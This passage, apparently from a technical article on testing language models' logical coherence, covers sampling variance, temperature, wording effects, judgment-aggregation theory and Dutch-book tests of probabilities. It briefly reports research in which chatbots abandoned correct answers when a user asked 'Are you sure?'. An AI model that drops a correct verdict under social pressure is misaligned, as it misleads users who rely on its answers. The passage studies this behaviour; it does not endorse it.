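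That dependence may come from anchoring instead of logic. A model that has answered yes twice may be more likely to answer yes again whatever the question, which would produce more rows of "yes, yes, yes" that happen to be consistent. To distinguish the two, the tester can write the earlier answers into the conversation instead of letting the model choose them. If the model is following the logic, its yes-rate for r should be close to 1 after "yes" to p and q, and close to 0 after "yes" to p and "no" to q. If either pair of answers affects the verdict on an unrelated question, such as whether a shop owes a customer a refund, the model is copying a pattern of answers.

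Conversation can also make a model abandon a verdict without new evidence. In *Ask Again, Then Fail*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked "Are you sure?" after a model had answered a question correctly. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 67 to 22 per cent. At temperature zero it fell from 62 to 19 per cent, so random sampling was not the main cause. In each case the model lost more than 65 per cent of its correct answers, whereas choosing every new answer by coin toss would have lost only about half. Current models may react differently, but the result is a reason to word the prompts in a joint session neutrally and not to comment on the model's answers between questions.

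### Does temperature zero remove the problem?

For one-word answers, setting the temperature to zero rounds every yes-rate to 0 or 1. This makes the answers stable, but it can make them more or less coherent, as the two examples show:

| Temperature | Clashes between p and ¬p (yes-rates 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1) | Inconsistent rows in the three-view case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 58% |
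| 1 | 18% | 48% |
| 2 | 38% | 47% |

In the three-view case, the model is more likely to answer yes to p and q, and no to r. At temperature zero it therefore answers "yes, yes, no" every time, although it would contradict itself only occasionally if its answers were sampled. A tester who saw only the temperature-zero answers would conclude that the model had a fixed and incoherent set of verdicts.

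*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites Miller's warning that a low temperature may only move the randomness elsewhere or bias the result. In a true-or-false test, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the variance from 1/12 to 1/4 and shifted the average from 2/3 to 3/4. These two changes probably come from different examples, because scores of 0 or 1 that average 3/4 have a variance of 3/16. Rounding would produce the same change in variance if the probabilities of "true" were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half would become 0 and half 1, so the questions would appear to differ much more than they do.

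Testers can no longer control the temperature of many recent models. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for that model. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message rejecting the setting for GPT-5 models. Testers may also be unable to read the probability of a yes directly. In another discussion, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message refusing token probabilities for reasoning models, although someone else reports getting some from GPT-5.1. Testers have to estimate yes-rates for models with these restrictions by asking repeatedly.

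### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

A model that always chooses the most likely token should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but hosted models often don't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

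Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows this effect in a large Qwen model. At temperature zero, 1,000 requests for information about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the relevant calculations with versions that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. The replacements were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test on a smaller model.

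Random variation is less likely to change a one-word verdict than a long text, unless the two answers are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and compared the token probabilities. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, but those in the middle of the range varied noticeably. This is because, with two options, a small change in the model's raw scores moves a probability a by an amount proportional to a(1 − a). The same change moves a probability of 0.5 about 25 times as far as a probability of 0.99.

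At temperature zero, a "yes" with a probability of 0.51 can therefore become a "no" when the server is busier, but one with a probability of 0.99 will not. At temperature 1, the yes-rate should change little, because a probability that varies slightly around 0.51 still produces a "yes" about half the time. Fu and colleagues tested only models running on a single graphics processor, so the variation could be larger in the systems that serve the biggest models.

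When a model reasons before answering, small differences have more chances to grow, because one changed token can change the rest of the text. The same happens with ordinary sampling. In Orth and colleagues' study at temperature 1, step-by-step reasoning lowered the intraclass correlation for both of the larger models on all three types of judgment, in one case from 0.93 to 0.85.

### Wording

Variation between wordings differs from variation between samples, because a model may answer one wording the same way every time and another wording the opposite way. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues developed an early method for separating the two in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). They gave 28 models moral scenarios with two possible actions, starting a new conversation for every question. They presented each scenario in six forms, combining three templates with two orders of the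 options. They sampled each form five times when one action was clearly better and ten times when neither was, all at temperature 1.

For each form, Scherrer and colleagues estimated the "action likelihood", the probability that the model's answer favours a given action, however it is phrased. They averaged this over the six forms. An average of 0.5 could mean that the model was undecided in every form, or that it always chose one action in three forms and always chose the other in the remaining three. To distinguish these cases, they calculated how uncertain the model was within each form and how much its answers differed between forms.

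Both patterns occurred on the clear-cut scenarios. Three small OpenAI models were fairly certain within each question form but changed their answers between forms. The smallest models from Google and BigScience were about equally uncertain in every form. These models are long obsolete, but the distinction still matters for coherence tests. If a tester picks a form at random for each question, some contradictions will come from mixing forms, even if the model never contradicts itself within one.

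Missing answers can also look like uncertainty. If a model gave no valid answer to any sample of a question form, Scherrer and colleagues set its action likelihood to 0.5. A tester who did this with yes-rates could not tell a refusal from an even split.

Some changes of wording push answers in a predictable direction. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) rephrased yes-or-no questions in four ways. Many models answered yes more often when the question invited agreement, as "The breach was serious, wasn't it?" would. Models had particular difficulty when an antonym replaced a key word and the answer should have flipped, for example if "Was the breach serious?" became "Was the breach minor?" Taking more samples of the same wording would measure these errors more precisely but would not remove them.

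### System prompts and other settings

Two users can ask the same model related questions under different system prompts, for example when they use different companies' products. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Raghav Subramaniam put 120 pairs of logically related questions to four models under six configurations, which varied the system prompt or the instruction to reason step by step. He measured how often the two answers contradicted each other when both came from the same configuration and when they came from different ones.

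The contradiction rate was roughly twice as high across configurations as within them, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The comparison within configurations makes this result convincing because it shows how many contradictions occur without a change of configuration. Pairs that involved finding the best explanation of some facts were the most fragile, and step-by-step reasoning made them more sensitive to a change of configuration.

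To see how large a shift is needed to double the clash rate, suppose the yes-rate for p is x under one configuration and y under another, and the yes-rate for ¬p is always one minus the rate for p. The clash rate across the two configurations then exceeds the average rate within them by exactly (x − y)². To double a rate of 10 per cent, (x − y)² has to average 0.1 over all questions, as it would if changing the configuration completely reversed the verdict on one question in ten and left the rest alone. Subramaniam's pairs had other logical structures, so the figures for his models would differ, but a doubling is hard to explain by small shifts alone.

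### A protocol for separating the two

A tester can separate fixed contradictions from random ones in five steps:

1. Fix the wording, system prompt and settings, and record the model version and the date.
2. Ask each question many times in separate sessions, and calculate its yes-rate with a 95 per cent confidence interval.
3. Take the most frequent answer to each question, leaving the question open if the interval includes 0.5, and check whether these answers can all be true together.
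4. Use the yes-rates to calculate how often a single row of answers would be inconsistent. If the most frequent answers are consistent, report this figure as variation.
5. Repeat the test in joint sessions and under other wordings and system prompts, and report each set of results separately.

For example, yes-rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 on the tenant agenda make 31 per cent of rows inconsistent. The most frequent answers are "yes, yes, yes", which is consistent, so the whole 31 per cent is random variation. With yes-rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the most frequent answers are "yes, yes, no", which is inconsistent. In that case 75 per cent of rows are inconsistent, and most of them contain that same contradiction.

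### How many samples are enough?

Estimating a model's yes-rate to a given precision takes more samples the closer the rate is to 0.5. The usual formula for a 95 per cent interval with a margin of error m is n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m², where n is the number of samples and a is the yes-rate. When a is 0.5, a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 96 samples, 5 points takes about 384, and 1 point takes about 9,600. The formula is unreliable when nearly all the answers are the same. If a model answers yes 20 times out of 20, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, which is more reliable in such cases, runs from 0.84 to 1.

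Often the tester only needs to know which answer is more frequent. The table gives the approximate number of samples needed for an 80 per cent chance that the interval excludes 0.5:

| True yes-rate | Samples per question |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 190 |
| 0.55 | 780 |
| 0.51 | 19,600 |

Five samples, a common choice, are too few to distinguish incoherence from random variation. Even five yeses out of five do not rule out an even split at the 95 per cent level, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 6 per cent of the time. If the true yes-rate is 0.6, the majority of five samples will be no 32 per cent of the time. A large agenda of questions needs extra care, since about one in twenty of the 95 per cent confidence intervals will miss the true rate.

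It is rarely worth taking 19,600 samples to find out whether a yes-rate is 0.51 or 0.49. For most purposes it is enough to know that the model is almost evenly split, and leaving the question open in step 3 records this.

More samples do not solve the three-view case, however. About 70 per question would usually be enough to establish that the more frequent answer is "yes" for p and q and "no" for r. Step 3 would then produce a contradiction, although each of the model's three views is coherent. The contradiction comes from taking a majority vote on each question separately. Only the joint sessions in step 5 would show that the model never gives those three answers together.

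## Can many sampled answers be combined into one coherent set?

A tester who wants one set of verdicts from a model whose answers vary has to combine many samples. The obvious method is to take a majority vote on each question. This produces the majority set, which contains, for each proposition, the answer that most samples give. In the three-view case, where every sample holds one of three equally likely coherent views, the majority set is incoherent:

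| Sample | p: broke the lease | q: serious | r: eviction justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| View A | yes | yes | yes |
| View B | yes | no | no |
| View C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two thirds of the samples accept p, two thirds accept q and two thirds reject r, but each two thirds is a different set of samples. This is the discursive dilemma from Kornhauser and Sager's court example, with samples in place of judges.

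Self-consistency is a popular technique that samples many answers and keeps the most common one, which makes it a majority vote of this kind. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to make language models more accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which 40 samples raised the score of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

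Voting works best when wrong answers are scattered. If 30 per cent of samples give the right number and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the right number still wins. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the right one needs more than half the samples. If the model is right in 40 per cent of samples, a majority vote over 21 samples is right about 17 per cent of the time. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) warns that voting amplifies errors in such cases, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models worse on most hard science problems.

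### More samples do not help

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) calculates how often a majority vote is inconsistent when every voter draws a coherent view independently from the same distribution. This assumption is an idealisation for judges, who hear the same arguments and talk to each other, but it describes model samples well, because a model given the same prompt in fresh sessions draws each answer from the same distribution.

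One of List's examples nearly matches the three-view case. Each view has a probability of 33 per cent, and "no, no, no" has the remaining 1 per cent.

| Number of voters | Chance of an inconsistent majority set |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22% |
| 11 | 62% |
| 31 | 91% |
| 101 | 99.9% |

As the number of samples grows, the majority set converges on the model's most likely answer to each question. If the yes-rates for p and q are above one half and the yes-rate for r is below it, those answers are "yes, yes, no", and the chance of inconsistency approaches 100 per cent. If any of the three rates is on the other side of one half, the chance falls towards zero. For example, if view A has a 55 per cent probability and views B and C have 20 per cent each, the chance of inconsistency falls from 30 per cent with 11 voters to about 1 per cent with 501.

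This can happen even when the model is usually right about each premise. Suppose that p and q are both true, and that each sample independently has a 70 per cent chance of judging each one correctly, then applies the linking rule without error. Each sample is coherent, but only 49 per cent of them accept r (0.7 × 0.7). A large enough vote will therefore accept p and q but reject r. List shows that a large vote avoids this inconsistency when the accuracy on each premise exceeds √0.5, or about 71 per cent.

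### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit's theorem of 2002 shows that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. In List's later statement, it applies to any agenda that contains two separate propositions and their conjunction, "p and q". (An agenda with "p or q" or "if p then q" instead has the same problem.) In the tenant case, r plays the part of the conjunction. No method of combining judgment sets can meet all four of these conditions:

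- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of consistent and complete judgment sets that the voters might hold.
- Collective rationality: the combined set is always consistent and complete.
- Systematicity: whether a proposition enters the combined set depends only on which voters accept that proposition, and the same criterion applies to every proposition.
- Anonymity: every voter counts equally.

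Endriss gives a short proof. Systematicity and anonymity together mean that only the number of voters who accept a proposition matters. If two propositions have equally many supporters, either both are in the combined set or neither is. Now take 101 samples:

| Number of samples | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| 49 | no | no | no |

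Exactly 51 samples accept each of p, q and ¬r, so the combined set must contain all three or none of them. If it contains all three, it is inconsistent. If it contains none, completeness requires it to contain ¬p, ¬q and r, which are also inconsistent.

The same argument works for any odd number of samples n ≥ 3, with (n − 1)/2 samples in the first row, one in each of the next two and (n − 3)/2 in the last. When n = 3, this is the three-view case. When n is even, if half the samples accept p and half accept ¬p, the combined set must contain both or neither, so it is either inconsistent or incomplete.

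A method that rarely fails might be good enough. Nehama studied this possibility for agendas like the tenant's in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2018). He considered methods that come close to deciding each proposition separately and almost always give a consistent result. Such a method must either reject one of the premises nearly every time or behave much like an "oligarchy", in which a proposition passes only if every member of a fixed group of voters accepts it. But Nehama assumed that voters choose among the four coherent patterns with equal probability, which few models will do. The failure rate his theorem rules out also shrinks with the square of the number of voters, so the theorem rules out little for votes over hundreds of samples.

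Another option is to change the logic. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) cites work by Porello in which majority voting is always consistent under certain non-classical logics. This changes what counts as a contradiction but not the verdicts themselves, so a landlord given the answers "yes, yes, no" would still not know what to do.

### Which conditions make sense for samples?

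The conditions have a different justification when the voters are samples. Anonymity makes sense for judges because they have a right to an equal vote. That reason doesn't apply to samples, but anonymity still makes sense for them because they come from the same prompt and the order in which the model produced them carries no information.

A tester could give more weight to samples in which the model was more confident, but this may not help much. In the experiments in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, the model was as confident at the answer token in samples that disagreed with the majority as in samples that agreed.

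Giving up anonymity altogether leaves only dictatorships, according to a theorem by Pauly and van Hees that List reviews. Although a dictatorship would be intolerable in a court, for a language model it only means keeping one sample from a joint session and discarding the others, which is how most people use a chatbot. The result is consistent whenever that sample is, but it is arbitrary, since in the three-view case a second tester would get a different view two times out of three.

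Systematicity is harder to defend because it requires the same criterion for every proposition, and a model may be much better at reading a fact from a file than at drawing a conclusion from several facts, or the reverse. It also requires the same criterion for a proposition and its negation. If the wording of a question pushes a model towards yes, as Takayama and colleagues found, 55 per cent for yes is weaker evidence than 55 per cent for no.

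Systematicity also prevents the verdict on r from depending on the samples' verdicts on p and q. Among people, the strongest reason for this restriction is that it guards against strategic voting. If a court votes on the premises and derives liability from them, a judge who wants to avoid a finding of liability can pretend to reject a premise. List reports that a method is immune to such manipulation only if it decides each proposition separately and never counts extra support against a proposition. A sample from a fresh session has no access to the other samples, so it cannot vote strategically. The tester is a more realistic source of manipulation, because they choose the questions, their order and the method of combining the answers.

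### When is a majority vote safe?

A majority vote over coherent samples always gives a consistent result if every minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has at most two members. If more than half the samples accept one proposition and more than half accept another, at least one sample accepts both. Since that sample is consistent, the two propositions are compatible. Three majorities need not have any sample in common, so the argument fails for minimally inconsistent sets of three or more.

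| Agenda | Largest minimally inconsistent set | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | {p, ¬p} | Yes |
| Two claims, where the linking rule says that p implies q | {p, ¬q} | Yes |
| The same two claims, with "if p then q" on the agenda | {p, if p then q, ¬q} | No |
| The tenant example | {p, q, ¬r} | No |
| Pairwise comparisons of three items | {A over B, B over C, C over A} | No |

The third row shows that adding a linking rule to the agenda, to test whether the model accepts it, can make a safe agenda unsafe.

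The safety of majority voting also depends on the samples being consistent before the vote. If a tester asks about p and ¬p in separate sessions and the yes-rates are 70 and 60 per cent, the majority set contains both p and ¬p. This contradiction comes from the model's answers rather than the vote, and taking more samples will not remove it.

A majority vote may be safe for a particular model even on an unsafe agenda. *Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List, 2010) describes several patterns of opinion that guarantee a consistent majority. In the tenant case, one of these guarantees means that the majority set is always consistent if at least one of views A, B and C never occurs. For example, a model might vary only in how strict it is with tenants, answering "yes, yes, yes" in some samples, "yes, no, no" in others and "no, no, no" in the rest. The vote is then safe because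 view C never occurs.

Dietrich and List also prove that, on a very large class of possible opinions, majority voting is the only method that gives every voter equal weight, treats acceptance and rejection alike and always produces a consistent result. There is therefore little reason to look for another method where majority voting is safe, and any alternative used where it fails must give up one of those properties.

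### Four alternatives

The table compares majority voting with four alternatives, first for three equally likely views and then for a model whose samples are 40 per cent view A, 30 per cent view B and 30 per cent view C. In the second case, the yes-rates are 70 per cent for both p and q and 40 per cent for r.

| Method | Three equal views | 40%, 30%, 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: accept whatever more than half the samples accept | {p, q, ¬r}, inconsistent | {p, q, ¬r}, inconsistent |
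| Threshold: accept whatever more than two thirds accept | Nothing | {p, q} |
| Premise-based: vote on p and q, then derive r | {p, q, r} | {p, q, r} |
| Conclusion-based: vote on r only | {¬r} | {¬r} |
| Distance-based: choose the coherent set closest to the samples | Tie between A, B and C | {p, q, r} |

All four methods avoid the contradiction, but they give different verdicts on whether eviction is justified. The conclusion-based method gives no verdict on p or q, so its result is incomplete by design.

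### Raising the threshold

If each sample is consistent and the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has k members, accepting only the statements that more than (k − 1)/k of the samples accept guarantees a consistent result. For the tenant agenda, k is 3, so a statement needs the support of more than two thirds of the samples. If p, q and ¬r all met that threshold, fewer than one third of the samples would reject each of them. Those rejections could not cover every sample, so at least one sample would accept all three, which no consistent sample can do.

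In the 40–30–30 case, p and q pass the threshold, but r (40 per cent) and ¬r (60 per cent) do not. The resulting set {p, q} is consistent but neither complete nor deductively closed. A tester could add r by hand, but that would amount to premise-based voting.

Larger agendas can need much higher thresholds. In pairwise comparisons of five items, a cycle can include all five, so the threshold is 80 per cent. A conclusion that depends on ten independent premises requires a threshold of 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

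Sampling error also matters when a yes-rate is close to the threshold. If the underlying yes-rate for p is 70 per cent and the threshold is two thirds, p enters the combined set only when at least 14 of 20 samples are yes, which happens about 61 per cent of the time. The combined set would then vary between batches of samples, though it would always be consistent.

A tester who insists on closure has almost no choice of aggregation rule. List reports that replacing completeness with closure, while keeping the other conditions, leads to oligarchies. If every sample has equal weight, the only oligarchy possible is unanimity. A single dissenting sample then blocks a proposition, so taking more samples makes the combined set smaller. A proposition with a yes-rate of 99 per cent has only a 37 per cent chance of unanimous support in 100 samples.

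A high threshold does not guarantee accuracy either. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, one Llama model's answers were less accurate in the group with the most agreement between samples than in the group with the least.

### Letting the premises decide

Premise-based voting always gives a complete and consistent result in the tenant case, because the vote settles p and q and the linking rule then settles r. In both examples, the result is to approve the eviction, although most samples reject it.

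If there are three or more premises, taking a majority vote on each and deriving the conclusion from the results can approve a conclusion that every sample rejects. Suppose eviction requires that the tenant breached the lease, that the breach was serious and that the landlord gave proper notice. If a different third of the samples denies each condition, every sample rejects eviction. Each condition still has a two-thirds majority, so the combined set accepts eviction.

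Whether this is a fault depends on where the model's errors are. If both premises are true and each sample gets each one right 70 per cent of the time, independently, a majority vote on each premise, taken over many samples, gives the correct result, while a vote on r is narrowly wrong. But suppose the breach was not serious and 60 per cent of samples wrongly say it was. The premise-based method then wrongly approves the eviction. A vote on r correctly rejects the eviction, because only 42 per cent of samples (0.7 × 0.6) accept both premises.

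The tester must also decide which propositions are premises. In *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and Mongin (2010) show how this choice can go wrong by putting the linking rule itself on the agenda and treating p, q and r as the premises. In the three-view case, the vote accepts p and q and rejects r, which implies that the rule is false, so the combined set rejects a rule that every sample accepts.

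List describes a more general version called the sequential priority rule. The tester considers the propositions in a fixed order and adopts the majority verdict on each, unless the earlier verdicts settle it. In the three-view case, the order p, q, r gives view A, the order r, p, q gives view B and the order r, q, p gives view C. The tester can therefore get any of the model's three views by choosing the order.

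### Choosing the closest coherent set

The distance-based rule treats all the propositions alike. For each complete and consistent judgment set, the tester counts how many verdicts differ from those in each sample and adds up the differences. The tester then chooses the set with the smallest total. The table gives the average number of differences per sample.

| Candidate set | Three equal views | 40%, 30%, 30% |
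|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| yes, no, no | 1.33 | 1.4 |
| no, yes, no | 1.33 | 1.4 |
| no, no, no | 1.67 | 1.8 |

Any two of the three views differ on two verdicts, so when they are equally common, they tie. A batch of samples will rarely contain exactly equal numbers of each, and the most common view in that batch will win. Another batch could easily produce a different winner. Reporting that the three views are nearly tied would be more informative than publishing the winner.

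Lang and colleagues call this the median rule and show that it depends only on how many voters accept each proposition. A tester can therefore apply it to yes-rates from separate sessions, where there are no complete rows of answers. But the rule gives the same three-way tie for a model that alternates between the three views and for the model in the previous section, which has the same yes-rates but never gives a coherent row.

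The median rule can also reject a proposition that every sample accepts, if keeping it would mean overturning enough other majority verdicts. The ranked agenda rule avoids this by considering propositions in order of support, from most to least, and skipping any that conflict with those already accepted. Unanimous verdicts come first and cannot conflict with each other, so the rule always accepts them. In the 40–30–30 case, it accepts p and q, skips ¬r and accepts r.

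The two rules can give very different results. In an example from Lang and colleagues with 17 voters and five propositions, they differ on three of the five. So a tester who calls a combined set "the closest" to the model's answers also needs to say which rule produced it. Rules that guarantee consistency on any agenda also tend to be computationally demanding, as Endriss notes. Four candidate sets are easy to compare, but an agenda with 20 independent propositions has more than a million of them.

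### Voting and checking in practice

Salla and colleagues compared majority voting with methods that check each answer for consistency. Their 390 case files consist of 120 relational puzzles, 100 cases about times and capacities, 80 about policies and 90 in which the facts leave some questions open. They tested every method on five models: DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B.

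In the voting method, the model reasoned through each question 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, and the most common of the three labels ("entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown") became the final answer.

The checking method goes through the questions in order. After each answer, a solver tests whether the case file and all the answers so far can be true together. If they cannot, the method changes the new answer to "unknown", which commits the model to nothing.

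The repair method first lets the model try to resolve the conflict. The model receives the case file, the question and the answers the solver found incompatible. It can change its latest answer, weaken the commitment that the answer implies or withdraw earlier answers. The method prefers repairs that leave earlier answers alone. After two failed attempts, it sets the latest answer to "unknown".

For DeepSeek-R1, the results were:

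| Method | Accuracy | Set-consistency rate | Time relative to direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Checking | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Checking and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Compared with direct answers, voting raised accuracy by six percentage points and consistency by seven. Consistency had much more room to improve, so voting removed 30 per cent of the wrong answers but only 16 per cent of the inconsistent sets. In the other four models, it removed 23 to 27 per cent of the wrong answers and 13 to 17 per cent of the inconsistent sets.

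Most of these gains came from step-by-step reasoning, which the model also used to generate the answers for the vote. Compared with a single line of reasoning, voting raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by two points and its consistency by three, but took more than twice as long. Higher accuracy could explain all of the improvement in consistency. If errors were independent, a rise in accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent would increase the share of five-question sets with no wrong answers from 33 to 47 per cent.

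This experiment does not show how often the discursive dilemma occurs. The 20 samples for each question were drawn separately, so no single sample answered the whole set, and the researchers could not compare the consistency of individual samples with that of the vote. In the 37 per cent of sets that were still inconsistent, some of the inconsistency may have come from combining coherent views. Other sets may contain a stable error, such as a verdict that contradicts the case file in nearly every sample.

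Checking had a far larger effect than voting. On average across the five models, checking raised the set-consistency rate from 52 to 84 per cent. Repair raised it further, to 91 per cent, or to 88 per cent when the researchers asked for a new label without showing the model which answers conflicted.

Checking should improve consistency, since it removes answers because they conflict. A method that drops every conflicting answer should reach 100 per cent consistency, and errors in translating answers into logic may explain why this one didn't. Accuracy is more informative, because a method could become perfectly consistent by discarding correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 was 85 per cent accurate with repair, slightly above its score with step-by-step reasoning and slightly below its score with voting.

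### Can the figures be trusted?

The two conflicting baselines for DeepSeek-R1 are part of a wider mismatch between Salla and colleagues' results tables:

| Model and source | Accuracy, direct | Consistency, direct | Consistency, checking | Consistency, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, main table | 80% | 56% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1, second table | 68% | 62% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, main table | 79% | 55% | 86% | 92% |
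| Qwen2.5-72B, second table | 65% | 58% | 88% | 95% |

The second table belongs to a lighter set of tests on eight models, which may have used different questions. Harder questions would explain its lower accuracy but not its fewer contradictions, since they normally lead to more. The gain from repair is similar in both tables, at 38 and 35 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 37 points in both for Qwen. The evidence is therefore stronger for a large improvement than for any particular value. Voting appears only in the main table, so its smaller effect can't be checked against the second.

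The reported revision costs are also puzzling. In the second table, DeepSeek-R1 with checking has an average cost of 1.8, although 92 per cent of its sets are consistent and so need no changes. If that average covers all the sets, the inconsistent ones would have to average more than 20 changes each, but a set has only about five questions. If it covers only the inconsistent sets, it could not be below 1, yet both tables include lower values.

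The steady share of "unknown" answers is also hard to explain. In the second table, checking raised it by only one point for DeepSeek-R1 but made an additional 30 per cent of the sets consistent. If at least one answer in each of those sets had changed to "unknown", the share should have risen by about six points. Either some answers must have changed from "unknown" to something else, or the method must have resolved many conflicts without changing an answer to "unknown".

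Checking favours earlier answers over later ones, like List's sequential priority rule, so its results can depend on the order of the questions. If the first answer is wrong and the second is right, the method may discard the right one. Letting the model withdraw earlier answers during repair raised the averages only slightly, from 89 to 91 per cent for consistency and from 80 to 81 per cent for accuracy.

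Salla and colleagues also describe a method that combines voting with checking, but report no results for it. The model answers each question many times, the solver removes any answer that conflicts with the verdicts already adopted, and the remaining answers go to a vote. In the three-view case, this would always produce a coherent set, but the verdict on eviction would depend on the order of the questions. If the tester asked about the breach and its seriousness first, only the samples in favour of eviction would survive the last check, so the verdict would be that eviction is justified, whereas asking about eviction first would give the opposite verdict.

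## Do a model's probabilities cohere better than its yes-or-no verdicts?

A tester who combines many samples into one set of verdicts may have to choose between views that the model gives equally often. With probabilities, the tester can record the even split instead. In the three-view case, the yes-rates of 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for r are coherent as probabilities, although the majority verdicts (yes to p, yes to q and no to r) are inconsistent.

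But the probabilities that current models give for linked propositions often break the rules of probability too. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how far the forecasts of fifteen models would have to move to become coherent. The average ranged from 0.2 to 20 percentage points.

### De Finetti's condition

The statistician Bruno de Finetti worked out the standard test of coherence in the 1930s. Kato (2026) states it geometrically in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*. Each consistent way of assigning true or false to the propositions is a pattern of 1s (true) and 0s (false). A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of these patterns, with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

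The tenant agenda has four consistent patterns, and only one set of weights can reproduce a given set of probabilities:

| Pattern (p, q, r) | Weight | For 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | P(r) | 1/3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | P(p) − P(r) | 1/3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | P(q) − P(r) | 1/3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 − P(p) − P(q) + P(r) | 0 |

The probabilities are coherent if none of the four weights is negative. In the three-view case, the weights are the shares of views A, B and C.

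If a model's answers are consistent in every joint session, its yes-rates in those sessions always pass this test, because they are an average of consistent patterns. But a model with inconsistent answers can also pass. The model from the earlier comparison that alternates between "yes, yes, no" and "no, no, yes" passes because it has the same three yes-rates. Passing therefore shows only that some mixture of consistent views could have produced the yes-rates.

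*Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (Ivanovska and Slavkovik, 2019) converts probabilities into verdicts by accepting any proposition whose probability reaches a chosen threshold above one half. The thresholds that guarantee consistent verdicts are the same as in voting, so the tenant agenda needs one above two thirds. A threshold of 0.6 turns the coherent probabilities of the three-view case into the inconsistent verdicts "yes, yes, no".

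Incoherent probabilities can also give consistent verdicts. A model that assigns 0.9 to p and 0.4 to ¬p would answer yes to p and no to ¬p, which is consistent, but the two probabilities add up to 1.3 instead of 1. Neither test is therefore stricter in general.

Ivanovska and Slavkovik also allow vaguer judgments, such as "the chance of p is at least 0.3", with "at least 0" serving as an abstention. They require each bound to be as strong as the others imply. Suppose r cannot be true unless p is, and a source gives p a chance of at least 0.3 and r a chance of at least 0.4. The two bounds are compatible, but p must be at least as likely as r, so the bound for p should also be 0.4. Leaving it at 0.3 omits a consequence of the source's own judgments, much as a set of verdicts does when it is not deductively closed.

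### A bet the model cannot win

Suppose a model gives p a probability of 0.8, q a probability of 0.7, and r, which is true exactly when p and q are both true, a probability of 0.3. These probabilities are incoherent because the probability that all three are false would have to be 1 − 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.2. If p is false 20 per cent of the time and q is false 30 per cent of the time, at least one of them is false at most 50 per cent of the time, so r must have a probability of at least 0.5.

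Betting turns this error into a loss. A bet on p pays 1 if p is true and nothing otherwise, so a model that puts p at 0.8 should regard 0.8 as a fair price for it. Someone sells the model a bet on p for 0.8 and a bet on q for 0.7, and buys a bet on r from it for 0.3. They start 1.2 ahead, and then the bets pay out:

| What turns out to be true | Paid to the model | Received from the model | Bettor's final gain |
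|---|---|---|---|
| p, q and r | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| p only | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| q only | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| None of them | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

The bettor gains at least 0.2 whatever happens. Such a combination of bets is a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that this makes searching for a Dutch book a complete test. If no Dutch book exists, no other check on the same probabilities can show that they are incoherent.

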